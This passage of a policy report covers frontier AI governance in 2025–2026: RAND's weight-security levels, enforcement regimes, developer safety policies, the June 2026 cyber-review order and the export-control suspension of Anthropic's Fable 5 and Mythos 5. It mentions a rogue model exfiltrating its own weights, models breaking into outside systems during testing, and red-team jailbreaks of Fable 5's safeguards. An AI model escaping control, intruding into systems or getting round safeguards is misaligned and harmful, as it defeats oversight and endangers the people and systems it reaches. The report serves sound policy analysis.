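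The researchers also divided attackers into five classes, from amateurs to the most capable states. With the experts' help, they scored each class from 1 to 5 on how likely it was to succeed with each attack against an average technology company. A defence generally belongs to the lowest security level whose corresponding attacker scores above 1. Eight of the attacks were probably beyond all but the two strongest classes, so a company worried only about criminals could ignore them.

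| Level | Whom it should stop | Examples of what it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs and untargeted attacks | Multifactor login, access logs, basic staff training |
| SL2 | Professionals making a moderate effort | Weights kept only on servers, encrypted transfers, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Access to weights only through restricted software, a programme against insider threats |
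| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state-backed groups | Isolated storage, hardware limits on outgoing data, vetting of investors |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Storage on a completely separate network, supervised access for everyone |

Each higher security level (SL) takes much more effort to reach. SL3 requires two independent layers of security, SL4 four, and SL5 eight. In 2024, RAND considered SL5 impossible at the time and thought developers would probably need help from national-security agencies to reach it.

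The experts broadly agreed about the two lowest levels but not about the highest. Some believed that the SL3 measures would keep out any attacker, while others thought that no system could seriously hinder a state's top-priority operation. Some also wanted to reduce the number of people with access to the weights to the low tens, which others considered unnecessary or unworkable. RAND therefore offered the levels as information for security teams and said they were not a complete standard or a compliance regime. Legislators who wrote "SL4" into a statute would give legal force to an estimate that the experts disputed.

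### Four ways to enforce the levels

In *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, a second RAND team (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) considered enforcement. They studied seven American security regimes, including those for nuclear plants, chemical facilities and health records, then sketched three compliance regimes for AI developers and a fourth, voluntary approach. They argue for intervention because the public would bear most of the harm from a catastrophic theft, so a developer that considers only its own losses will spend too little on preventing one.

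| | Government standards | Authorisation for federal use | Industry certification | Self-regulation with help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Computing power used in training | Use of the model by federal agencies | A developer's decision to join | None |
| What it regulates | Security against theft, misuse and tampering | Security, according to the sensitivity of the agency's data | Security controls that members agree on | Whatever the developer chooses |
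| Who enforces it | A regulator in the Commerce Department | The General Services Administration, with outside auditors | A consortium, with outside auditors | Nobody |
| What is public | Yearly summary; names of developers that fail to comply | No public reporting specified | Register of certified models; failures to comply | Whatever the developer publishes |
| What happens on a breach | Correction plan, fines, suspension of operations | Correction plan, then loss of authorisation | Correction plan, then loss of certification | No set penalty |

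Under the first plan, Congress would turn CAISI into a regulator called the AI Safety and Security Institute. The strictest duties would apply to developers that use more than 10^26 arithmetic operations to train a model. These developers would have to write security plans to keep out hostile states, and government hackers would test their defences. All covered developers would have to report serious incidents within 72 hours. Employees could report violations confidentially, with protection against retaliation.

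A developer that failed an inspection would first get a deadline for repairs, perhaps 30 days for a critical fault. In the researchers' example, fines for the worst violations start at $10 million and grow by $5 million a day. They suggest capping the total at a percentage of annual revenue, such as 2%. A company with $20 billion in annual revenue would reach its $400 million cap after about 11 weeks, and a rich developer might prefer to pay. The more serious threat is therefore probably the regulator's power to halt training or deployment until the developer repairs the fault.

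The second plan relies on the government's purchasing power. Federal agencies already use a programme called FedRAMP to approve cloud services, and officials could extend it to AI without a new statute. The most sensitive work, such as analysis of Top Secret intelligence, would require the equivalent of SL5. But the earlier RAND report described SL5 as out of reach, so unless security technology improved, the top tier might have no qualified suppliers. A developer could also avoid the requirements by not selling to the government.

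Mitch and colleagues expect an industry consortium to understand the technology better and to write rules that engineers take seriously, but it would have trouble enforcing them. The researchers found that the industry-led security regimes of American electricity companies and payment-card firms still depend on powers authorised by government for enforcement. An AI consortium could only threaten to embarrass its members, and it might drive them away if it were strict.

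Under the fourth approach, the government would help developers that wanted help. It could write technical standards with them, share classified warnings, check the backgrounds of job applicants and test company defences. This approach is the cheapest for industry but offers the weakest protection. Mitch and colleagues don't recommend one approach over the others. They write that government-led regimes and strict standards may be justified if officials believe frontier AI could eventually cause a catastrophe, and that voluntary schemes may suffice if officials expect less harm.

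### What developers promise

Many companies have already promised voluntarily to secure their model weights. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (December 2025), by METR, a research organisation that evaluates frontier models, compares 12 published policies and finds weight security in all but that of the South Korean company Naver. Nine of the 12 also set capability thresholds, such as the ability to help someone make a biological weapon, at which the developer promises stronger precautions. Developers thus include protection against theft in their safety policies, and many justify it by the harm a stolen model could do.

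Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) shows how such promises change. The first version, from September 2023, used what the company calls if-then commitments. If a model exceeded a certain capability level, Anthropic would introduce stricter safeguards, including some against weight theft. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research institute GovAI, the company also promised to pause development if it could not put the required measures in place in time.

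The security half of Anthropic's AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) standard required the company to show that a model was "highly protected" against thieves who did not work for a state. In May 2025, Anthropic amended a footnote to exclude sophisticated insiders, and all insiders working under a state's influence, from this requirement (Anthropic, 2026). Before that, it had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated" insiders working under a state's influence. The company called the revision minor, but RAND's SL3 is meant to stop insiders, and most of the experts RAND consulted regarded them as a significant source of risk. A reader who equated the similarly named ASL-3 and SL3 would overestimate what Anthropic had promised.

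Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. In the July version, it promises to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections and says that models able to replace the scarce experts needed for new chemical or biological weapons would probably need security roughly equal to SL4. But it presents SL4 as a recommendation for the whole industry and says that it cannot commit to following such recommendations alone. Anthropic argues that if a careful developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

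This point is fair when several companies have equally capable models, because a thief who can't steal one company's weights can try another's. It is much weaker when one company is ahead, since only its weights offer the new capability. Anthropic partly allows for this by promising that, if it has a significant lead with a model capable of automating AI research, it will delay development and deployment until it can make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk.

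Outsiders can check only part of this. Anthropic publishes a report on its models' risks every three to six months, but the chief executive and another company official decide whether the assessment is adequate. The policy requires an outside review if a report covers a model past the threshold for automated AI research and its public version omits important information. A trust that oversees the company can also request a review. About once a year, a third party checks whether Anthropic followed its procedures, but not whether the protections work. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, complained in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company promises to make a good argument and then decides for itself what counts as one.

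Anthropic also removes details from its published safety roadmap, partly to avoid telling attackers about its current protections. This is sensible, and RAND's own SL4 measures include restricting sensitive details of the security system, but it leaves the public relying on guesses. *Security*, an undated talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, estimated that most frontier developers were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, with perhaps a few beginning on SL4, and added that no company had stated this publicly. If the estimate is about right, most developers had not yet reached the level meant to stop criminal syndicates, or the higher levels meant to stop spies.

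### Export licences and distillation

In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, the US Commerce Department issued a binding rule called the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion. Most of it dealt with chip exports, but it also required a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations. It made an exception for companies based in a group of close allies. Developers had until 15 May 2025 to comply. Two days before that deadline, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the framework and told officials not to enforce it, arguing that the rule would have stifled innovation and damaged relations with the many countries that the Biden administration had placed in a lower tier.

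Export licensing is poorly suited to preventing theft, because thieves would ignore the requirement. The framework would mainly have affected what owners did with their weights. It could have prevented theft only indirectly, by keeping developers from storing weights in places where a hostile government could seize them or where guards were easier to bribe. When the government returned to export controls in 2026, it used them to restrict access to deployed models.

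Distillation allows a rival to copy some of a model's abilities without obtaining its weights. The rival sends the model many prompts through its public service, collects the answers, and trains a second model to give similar ones. The copy is usually imperfect, and the rival still has to pay for training, but it avoids much of the research that went into the original. The rival can also train the copy without the original's refusals.

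RAND listed distillation among its 38 attack routes. One of its SL3 measures limits how many answers a customer can obtain with the same credentials, but a rival can open more accounts. The developer then has to verify who its customers are and look for suspicious patterns in their queries, much as a bank does to detect money laundering.

The American proposals of 2026 against distillation also face a problem of definition. Developers distil their own large models to make smaller and cheaper ones, and a shopkeeper who trains a spam filter on a chatbot's answers does much the same on a tiny scale. To prohibit only the objectionable kind, legislators would have to define it by quantity, purpose or the customer's nationality, and a developer can rarely tell any of these from a single prompt. The defendant would often be a foreign company outside the reach of American courts, so in practice the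 burden would probably fall on the developer that sold access.

### What the locks protect

Rules against theft mostly regulate premises, staff and networks, much as security rules at a weapons laboratory do. The controls that Anthropic planned in 2024 for ASL-3 include searching offices for listening devices, requiring more than one person to approve access to weights, and planting fake weights to catch intruders. At the higher security levels, RAND's experts would also have a developer ban unauthorised devices, occasionally test its employees' integrity and check all its suppliers, including those of its air conditioners.

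Much less of RAND's framework concerns how the model behaves. RAND included some screening of hostile prompts, but mainly to stop people from using them to get at the weights, and it explicitly excluded misuse through ordinary accounts. A developer could in principle reach SL5 even if its model explained nerve agents to its paying customers. The levels also don't help anyone decide whether a developer should build a particular model, because RAND assumes that the model exists and is worth guarding.

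One objection to these rules is that weight security protects the developer and not the public. The weights are the developer's most valuable property, and it would want to protect them even if the model were harmless. On this view, a government that sends its own hackers to test the developer's security, or vets its job applicants for free, is subsidising a private firm. People who defend ordinary AI systems against attack also worry that weight security competes with their work for the same officials and budgets. Better guards at the developer's data centre do not help a hospital whose chatbot obeys instructions hidden in an email.

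Mitch and colleagues answer the first complaint. If a terrorist uses stolen weights to cause a disaster, most of the victims will own no shares in the company. The developer's interest in preventing theft overlaps with the public's but does not equal it, and regulation can make up the difference. How much public money this justifies depends on how dangerous the model is, and measuring that requires capability tests, which are usually called safety work. A June policy proposal from Anthropic (2026) even classifies the unauthorised copying of weights as a "critical safety incident".

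Weight security may also help contain a misbehaving model. *Securing AI from exfiltration* lists, among other dangers, a rogue system that copies itself out of the developer's control and spreads. Such a system would have to obtain its own weights, a skill covered by the British institute's replication tests, and a barrier that stops a spy from removing the weights can also stop the model. If the weights take up two terabytes and the hardware lets only one megabyte a second leave the storage system, copying them out would take a person or a program more than three weeks. However, RAND's experts argued heatedly about such limits, and some thought them ineffective and seriously harmful to legitimate use.

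Containment also has to account for the access developers give their own models. A company that uses AI agents to write its security code gives them insider access. Anthropic says it will log all critical development work and use AI to search the logs for suspicious behaviour by insiders, including AI systems. But an agent like the one in the hospital example can do harm without moving its weights.

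Most anti-theft measures treat authorised people as legitimate, so they also fail to guard against misuse by the company's own leaders. For models that could automate AI research, Anthropic recommends controls that would stop even the chief executive from using the models to cause a catastrophe. This goes well beyond protecting company property, but it is one of the industry-wide recommendations that Anthropic does not promise to follow on its own.

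### When the weights are public

These rules do little once a developer has published the weights, because anyone can then download them. RAND observes that guarding particular copies no longer has any value. The Biden administration exempted published weights from its export rule for much the same reason.

A rule against the theft of model weights does not stop the developer from publishing them. A company might face heavy fines for letting a spy copy its weights and still be free to release them to everyone the next day. Legislators who consider a capability too dangerous to be stolen would need a separate rule about publication, and RAND recommends basing the decision to publish on whether the model's risks justify controlling access. That requires assessing the model itself, because inspecting the developer's security does not reveal how dangerous the model is.

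Open models from foreign developers further reduce the value of keeping weights secret. According to *Securing AI from exfiltration*, most of the known frontier models from China have fully open weights. The British institute found that they trail the leading closed models in cyber skills by four to seven months. If that gap holds, a thief gains only a few months' head start before a similar model is free to download.

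## The June 2026 executive order and its cyber capability test

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). Under the order, the government would measure one kind of danger, a model's skill at cyberattack, before the developer releases the model. The order does not contain the word "safety", but it revives the idea, which the first safety institutes put into practice, that officials should examine the most capable models before other people can use them.

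### Why the administration wanted early access

Trump revoked President Biden's AI order on his first day in office, and JD Vance told the Paris summit that hand-wringing about safety would not win the future. The administration changed its mind as the models became more skilled. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which was unusually good at finding software vulnerabilities. Anthropic gave only selected partners access, through a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could repair their own software before attackers had similar tools. TechTarget's *Trump AI order targets frontier model prerelease review* (2026) attributes the restricted rollout to concern that the model could discover vulnerabilities on its own. Mondaq's *New Executive Order Sets Voluntary Framework For AI Oversight And Cybersecurity* (2026) names Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as the catalyst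 for the administration's change.

Officials could take this danger seriously without accepting the rest of the safety agenda. Howard Lutnick had already told CAISI to concentrate on "demonstrable risks", and a cyberattack is easy to demonstrate because an engineer can run the code and see whether it breaks in. The House Republican Policy Committee's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security EO One Pager* (2026) describes models that find unknown vulnerabilities, write working exploits and carry out complex operations with little human help. This description resembles the hospital example, except that the threat comes from an adversary instead of a hypothetical failure.

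The models were also useful to the government. In the order, Trump told officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cybersecurity tools, including the most capable models where appropriate. He also told the Treasury to form a clearinghouse with industry to find and check vulnerabilities and distribute fixes. The administration wanted rapid deployment, and early access was partly a way to get the models for defense before attackers got them.

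Trump nearly signed the order on 21 May. The White House had invited leading AI executives before it abruptly postponed a nearly identical draft, according to Lennett's *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (2026). Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump Signs Order Inviting Voluntary Review of Frontier AI Models* reports that Trump's concerns included the length of the review. The May draft allowed the government up to 90 days with a model and the signed order allows 30, while some industry officials had wanted 14, according to the lobbying firm BGR's analysis, *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The dispute in May seems to have been mostly about the length of the review, since the signed order kept the principle of early access.

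### How a model qualifies

Trump gave three agencies 60 days to build the system. They were the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's most sensitive networks, and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps defend civilian networks. Their first task was to develop a classified process for benchmarking "advanced cyber capabilities" and to set the threshold above which a model is a "covered frontier model".

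A cyber benchmark usually gives a model a set of tasks, such as finding a planted flaw or breaking into a simulated network, and counts how many it completes. Nobody outside the process knows which tasks the agencies chose or what score they set as the threshold. The agencies may share assessments with developers "as appropriate", so a company might learn that its model falls below the threshold without learning by how much.

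The NSA's director makes the decision after consulting the national cyber director, the president's science adviser, the head of CISA and defence officials. The order's wording lets the director set the threshold, and lawyers think it also covers designating individual models. Cooley's *AI Executive Order Creates Voluntary Framework for Frontier Models* (2026) predicts that the director will make those designations. It also contrasts the classified benchmark with the European Union's AI Act, whose criteria are public.

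The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework. A developer could ask the government whether a model under development qualifies. If it does, the developer could give the government access for up to 30 days, under rules to protect confidentiality and intellectual property. The two sides would then choose the "trusted partners" who get the model early.

The order gives the government time to prepare and a say in who else gets the model early. It does not require an official to approve the model or the developer to fix what the testers find, and developers are free not to ask for testing at all. A place on the partner list could be commercially valuable, because a bank that has spent a month repairing its systems is better off than a competitor that has not.

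Under a further clause, nothing in "this section" authorises any mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for developing or releasing a model. Officials therefore cannot cite this section as their authority for a licence. The clause does not cancel their powers under other laws, which another section of the order expressly preserves, so some summaries overstate it when they call it a prohibition on licensing.

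### Thirty days before what?

Under the order, the government's 30 days come before the developer's planned release of the model to "other trusted partners". Infosecurity Magazine reported this timing, but other press accounts differ. JURIST's *Trump signs executive order calling for government access to frontier AI models* (2026) places the 30 days before public release, and the Washington Examiner's *Trump signs AI order creating voluntary system for early government access* (2026) places them before companies release models "more broadly".

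Counting the 30 days back from a model's limited release rather than its public release can give the government access months earlier. If a developer plans to give a model to a group of banks on 1 October and to the public on 1 December, government access could start on 1 September under the order. Counting from the public release would delay access to 1 November, a month after the banks received the model.

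The order seems to assume a staged release like that of Mythos Preview, first to the government, then to partners, then to the public. It does not set the length of the partner stage, so the 30 days do not limit the total wait before public release. It also does not specify what happens when a developer skips the partner stage, as a company that publishes its weights for anyone to download may do.

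### What a cyber trigger leaves out

A model with modest cyber skills would not qualify, even if it could guide a novice through making a pathogen or often disobeyed its operators. Many developers' own policies have thresholds for dangers other than cyberattacks, including help with biological weapons.

The gap may be smaller than it looks. General-purpose models tend to improve at many things together, so a leading company's next flagship model will probably cross a cyber threshold. Once officials have access to a model, the order does not restrict them to cyber tests. The gap matters most for specialised models, such as those trained mainly on biological data, and for smaller general models with one dangerous skill.

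Loss of control is harder to detect with a cyber benchmark. The benchmark measures some of the capabilities involved, since an AI system would need to get past security to copy itself elsewhere, but it provides almost no evidence of whether the system is inclined to use them against its operators. Two models with the same score could behave quite differently when an instruction conflicts with a goal. To find that out, researchers need other tests that set up such conflicts and record what the model does.

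The order's timing also leaves out internal use. Access comes before release to partners, but a developer may use a model internally for months before then, and may never release it. In the summer of 2026, models from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into outside systems while the companies were testing or training them. A review tied to release can come too late for this kind of incident, even if the model would easily have met the cyber threshold.

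In another section of the order, Trump told the attorney general to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI, including AI agents, to break into computers. This covers the thief and the dishonest customer in the hospital example. It is much less clear whom a prosecutor would charge if nobody had instructed the agent.

### The memorandum on military and intelligence AI

Three days after the order, on 5 June, Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). It covers the AI that the armed forces, the intelligence agencies and other national-security bodies use themselves. Those systems must be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable", and the memorandum defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action as needed. It defines incident response to cover technical malfunctions as well as attacks. The memorandum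 doesn't use the word "safety" either, but much of what it describes is what engineers mean by safety.

The memorandum still does not fill the gap. It covers only models that these agencies adopt, and it creates no review of commercial releases. The published text does not mention biology, although Trump also ordered a classified annex, which might. Agencies are to help willing companies protect their models from theft, for instance by vetting staff and sharing intelligence about attackers.

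The memorandum's idea of control differs from that of safety researchers on one point. The agencies must ensure, through contracts or other means, that no company can disable or substantially change a system they depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. A commander has good reason to want this, but a developer's ability to switch off or retrain a misbehaving model is also a safeguard, and under the memorandum the developer would need permission to use it.

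Trump's memorandum also rescinded Biden's National Security Memorandum 25 of October 2024, which had told CAISI's predecessor to seek voluntary tests of unreleased models, including for help with biological and chemical weapons and for autonomous malicious behaviour. The new order replaced only the cyber part of that instruction. CAISI's 2025 task list still covers biological and chemical risks, so the government can test for them by agreement with a developer, but no longer under a presidential instruction.

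Readers have interpreted the memorandum in opposite ways. Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, reads it together with the order as a sign of a "more cautious, custodial stance". *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), by the privacy group EPIC, accuses the administration of paying "lip service" to constitutional rights. Klare is right that the government took more interest in what models can do. On EPIC's criticism, the memorandum's main instruction is to adopt AI faster, and its requirements about control apply within that effort.

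### The framework nobody has published

The 60 days ended on 1 August. In late July, Hess (2026) reported in *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models* that the review process, the definition of a frontier model, and whether the framework was truly voluntary were still uncertain. Publishing the framework would have settled most of these questions. Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the White House instead announced it had met the deadline and declined to disclose the framework's contents, who had seen them, or when companies would start using it.

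The order classifies the benchmark but does not require the framework to be secret. By September, a coalition from the left and the right was asking for the framework to be published. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, objected that the large companies had read the rules while open-source developers were mostly left out of the preview. Without access to the procedure, a start-up can't plan a release around it.

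In *The Many Open Questions*, Conner (2026) also asks whether the framework prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. Such a restriction would matter a good deal to the British institute, which relies on voluntary access to American models.

The Protect Democracy Project, a nonprofit, sued under the Freedom of Information Act and reached an agreement with the administration in September. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the national cyber director's office nevertheless refused to produce key documents in early November. Five months after the order, the public still could not read the framework it called for.

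### Commerce, the intelligence agencies and the new Force

The Commerce Department and the intelligence agencies were competing to test frontier models. Commerce had CAISI, existing agreements with developers, and experience with unclassified work that it could publish. The NSA had skilled hackers and access to classified information. According to BGR, the May draft did not include the commerce secretary among the officials to consult. The signed order adds the secretary, acting through the standards agency that houses CAISI, to those consulted on designing the system. But it omits Commerce from the list of those the NSA's director must consult about the threshold, and it does not mention CAISI.

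This choice affects which dangers the government looks for. The NSA is well placed to judge whether a model can break into a network, but it has no particular expertise in pathogens, and the order names no role for the health department. The choice also affects what outsiders learn, because an intelligence agency rarely publishes its methods. Commerce lost more influence in the autumn, when CAISI's staff began reporting informally to the White House.

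On 29 September Trump and the heads of six companies, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, and that Trump would name someone to oversee it. These duties resemble corporate governance more than a weapons test. In principle, an auditor could examine biological risks or loss of control, which the cyber benchmark does not cover. But the accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it, though Trump called it "morally binding".

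| | June order and framework | Memorandum of 5 June | White House Accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Score on a classified cyber benchmark, if the developer takes part | Use by a national-security agency | A company's signature |
| What it regulates | Early access to the model and the choice of partners | Reliability, control and security of the agencies' AI | Internal controls, audits and board oversight |
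| Who enforces it | Nobody; the NSA's director decides what is covered | Agency heads, through contracts | Nobody with legal power |
| What is public | The order, but neither the benchmark nor the framework | The memorandum, but not its annex | The accord |
| What happens on a breach | No set penalty | Possible loss of contracts | No set penalty |

On 4 October Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new Super Intelligence Force. Its vice chair is Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, so the two leading posts went to intelligence and defence officials. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reports that the force is to consult consumers, religious organisations, public interest groups, operators of critical infrastructure and AI companies. The National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ's New Super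 Intelligence Task Force* (2026) reports that the Justice Department formed its own task force to coordinate prosecutions and serve as the department's main contact with Clayton's group. Its stated targets are those who misuse AI, including foreign states, criminal organisations and fraudsters.

The Force has shown little interest in new legislation. On 4 November Michael promised to publish, within a week or two, the laws that already apply to AI companies. The Straits Times' *US Pentagon chief tech officer says government will detail laws* quotes him warning that without such a framework, "535 legislators" would write a regulation that could kill the industry. He had earlier called existing law more than sufficient, based on his own reading and a conversation with the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, according to Infobae's *El Pentágono dará a conocer qué leyes rigen a los laboratorios*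 (2026). The Force is also preparing a plan for responding to AI incidents, which may cover more than the June order did.

The Democrats who take over Congress in January have promised investigations, and Lau and colleagues list AI companies' disclosure of safety incidents among the subjects. Committee chairs will be able to subpoena documents, and cleared members can read classified ones in private. House members of both parties have also launched an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which plans to examine both incidents in which AI systems malfunction and incidents in which someone compromises them.

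### Light review or informal licence

The administration presents the order as a modest measure. The White House's fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), contrasts Biden's "top-down regulatory approach" with working alongside industry. It also describes the goal as rapidly deploying "the best and safest tech", whereas the order refers to "the best and most secure technology". The fact sheet evidently uses "safest" and "most secure" interchangeably.

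The order's supporters can argue that its trigger is narrow, that engineers know how to measure the skill it tests, and that the burden lasts no more than 30 days. Victoria Espinel, head of the trade group Business Software Alliance, praised the "voluntary and phased approach" in a statement quoted by TechTarget. If the worry is that a model will expose flaws in hospitals and banks, a month to look for those flaws is a proportionate response, and officials don't have to settle any argument about superintelligence first. A broader trigger would have required slower and more disputed tests for biology and loss of control.

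Measurability is less of an advantage if nobody outside government can see the measure. Developers can't tell whether the threshold is sensible, and voters can't tell whether officials applied it evenly. The case for secrecy is that a published list of tasks would show attackers what the government fears and let developers train their models on the answers. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, accepts that a security review before release is reasonable. In response to the case for secrecy, she writes that export rules have for decades given public thresholds, such as the length of an encryption key, while the government kept its methods of assessment classified. Officials could likewise name the automated cyber capabilities that trigger a review and keep the test itself secret.

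The government also may not be able to do much with its 30 days. Trump ordered the Tech Force, a federal recruitment scheme, expanded to hire more cybersecurity specialists. Six months after its launch, it had hired ten people in total, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026).

A stronger criticism is that the framework is voluntary only in name. Lawyers raised it within weeks. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) called the order "voluntary in form", and Mondaq's account warned that the risk of national-security scrutiny could make participation nearly mandatory. Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* (2026) said the order might become the foundation for more substantial oversight. By August, De Mooy could cite a 19-day shutdown of Anthropic's frontier models under an export-control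 order and a two-week restricted rollout of OpenAI's GPT-5.6. Conner's title calls the result a "de facto" licensing system.

Michael has since strengthened the critics' case. According to Infobae, he said that the government can use export controls against AI companies that do not cooperate, and gave Anthropic as his example. His account has not been independently confirmed. It also concerned a refusal to withdraw a model, which is different from declining to submit one for review. No public evidence shows that the government has punished a company for staying out of the framework. But a developer deciding whether to take part will have heard the remarks of the Force's vice chair, and it can lose both government contracts and export permission. The order's disclaimer does not protect against either loss, because the government's powers over contracts and exports come from outside the order.

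## The export-control order that took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline

On 12 June 2026, ten days after President Trump signed his executive order on voluntary review, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop giving foreign nationals access to its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic switched both models off for everyone that evening, and the department withdrew its order on 30 June. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, describes the department's order as the first known use of export controls on a particular frontier model.

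### From release to withdrawal

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model, on 9 June. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against helping with cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of Project Glasswing partners for defensive work. The US government, the British AI Security Institute and private testers had helped test Fable 5's safeguards by attacking them in the weeks before release, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

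Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, then found a way round those safeguards. According to a Wall Street Journal report cited in SiliconANGLE's *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (2026), Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, called Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and other officials to tell them about it.

At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, requiring it to obtain an individual licence to provide Fable 5 or Mythos 5 to any "foreign person", wherever that person was. The requirement applied until further notice and covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Lutnick gave the company 90 minutes to comply, according to HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026). He threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to The Straits Times' *Lutnick’s letter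 to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*. The company's older models stayed online.

Technical staff from the company and the government met repeatedly over the next two weeks. On 26 June Lutnick allowed a list of American organisations to use Mythos 5 again. On 30 June, 18 days after the order began, the department lifted the remaining controls. Fable 5 returned on 1 July, after being unavailable to the public for 19 days.

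### What the two sides dispute

The Commerce Department declined to comment on the letter, so the public heard the government's case mainly from David Sacks, a former White House AI czar who co-chairs the president's council of science advisers. Lawrence (2026), in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, reported that an unnamed senior official also blamed Anthropic's "recklessness".

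| | Government side | Anthropic's side |
|---|---|---|
| Did officials approve the release? | No answer in Sacks's account | Yes, according to a person close to the company |
| Did officials ask for a fix first? | Yes; Sacks says Anthropic refused to fix or withdraw the model | Neither of its two statements mentions the request |
| How serious was the bypass? | It made a "cyber weapon" usable, according to Sacks | It was narrow and exposed minor flaws that other models can find |
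| Did officials explain themselves? | Lutnick cited a risk of diversion to foreign military intelligence | The letter gave no specific details, and the evidence was only verbal |

The claim that officials approved the release comes from one unnamed person quoted in *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, a Reuters report carried by iTnews. If the claim is true, the government reversed its own decision within three days.

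The two sides agree on roughly what happened in Amazon's test. The researchers got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, and that all eight models the company tested, including its own small Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. This would be strong evidence that the bypass gave attackers nothing new, but Anthropic ran the comparison itself and had a lot of money at stake. According to Rasser's *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (2026), it was still unclear in late July whether any third party had validated Amazon's claims.

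Anthropic's broader defence of its safeguards is more doubtful. On 12 June it said that nobody had shown it a worrying bypass that led to a harmful result. Three days earlier Xander Davies, who leads the British institute's team of attackers, had posted that his team obtained malicious answers from Fable 5 within a few hours and, after two more days, sometimes got it to carry out several malicious steps in a row. SiliconANGLE reported that Davies described "substantial progress" towards a universal jailbreak, one that defeats the safeguards across a wide range of tasks. Anthropic's statement is hard to reconcile with his post unless the company regarded those results as harmless. It isn't known whether the British work influenced the order.

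The two sides also used different standards. Officials treated a single successful bypass as a failure of the safeguards, which is how security researchers usually judge a defence. Anthropic asked how much harm the bypass made possible, which is closer to how safety engineers think. Anthropic relies on several layers of protection, including training the model to refuse, smaller AI systems called classifiers that block suspicious requests, and monitoring for misuse. It sets the classifiers to block many harmless requests too, as a margin of safety, and it argued that Amazon's researchers had got through only requests within this margin. It also argued that no developer can prevent every bypass, so recalling models over narrow bypasses would stop nearly all new releases.

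### How access becomes an export

Export law normally applies to things that leave the country. The Export Administration Regulations, which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security administers, also cover "technology", meaning the information needed to develop, produce or use controlled items. Under the deemed-export rule, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's country. An engineer in Boston who shows controlled designs to a French colleague there is legally exporting them to France. Lawful permanent residents do not count as foreign persons under the rule.

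Lutnick imposed the control through an "is informed" letter, in which the bureau tells one company that it needs a licence for a particular kind of transaction. The requirement takes effect immediately, without the public consultation that a new regulation normally needs. The bureau had previously used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China, according to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026).

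The letter cited a regulation on military-intelligence uses and a statutory power to set interim controls on emerging technology. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the military-intelligence regulation was an odd choice because it concerns users from a defined set of countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. Lutnick applied it to every foreigner, including citizens of close allies, and did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models made possible.

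It is also unclear whether using a model over the internet is an export. The weights are the easiest part of a model to treat as technology, but they never leave Anthropic's servers. A control on the weights alone would mostly affect foreign employees who work with them directly. Rozenshtein warns that such a control might exclude some of the researchers needed to fix the safeguards.

The government could instead argue that the model's answers are technology when they contain information needed to develop controlled items, such as tools for cyberattacks. The regulations' definition of technology gives this argument some support, but Lutnick's letter restricted the models themselves and did not identify any type of answer.

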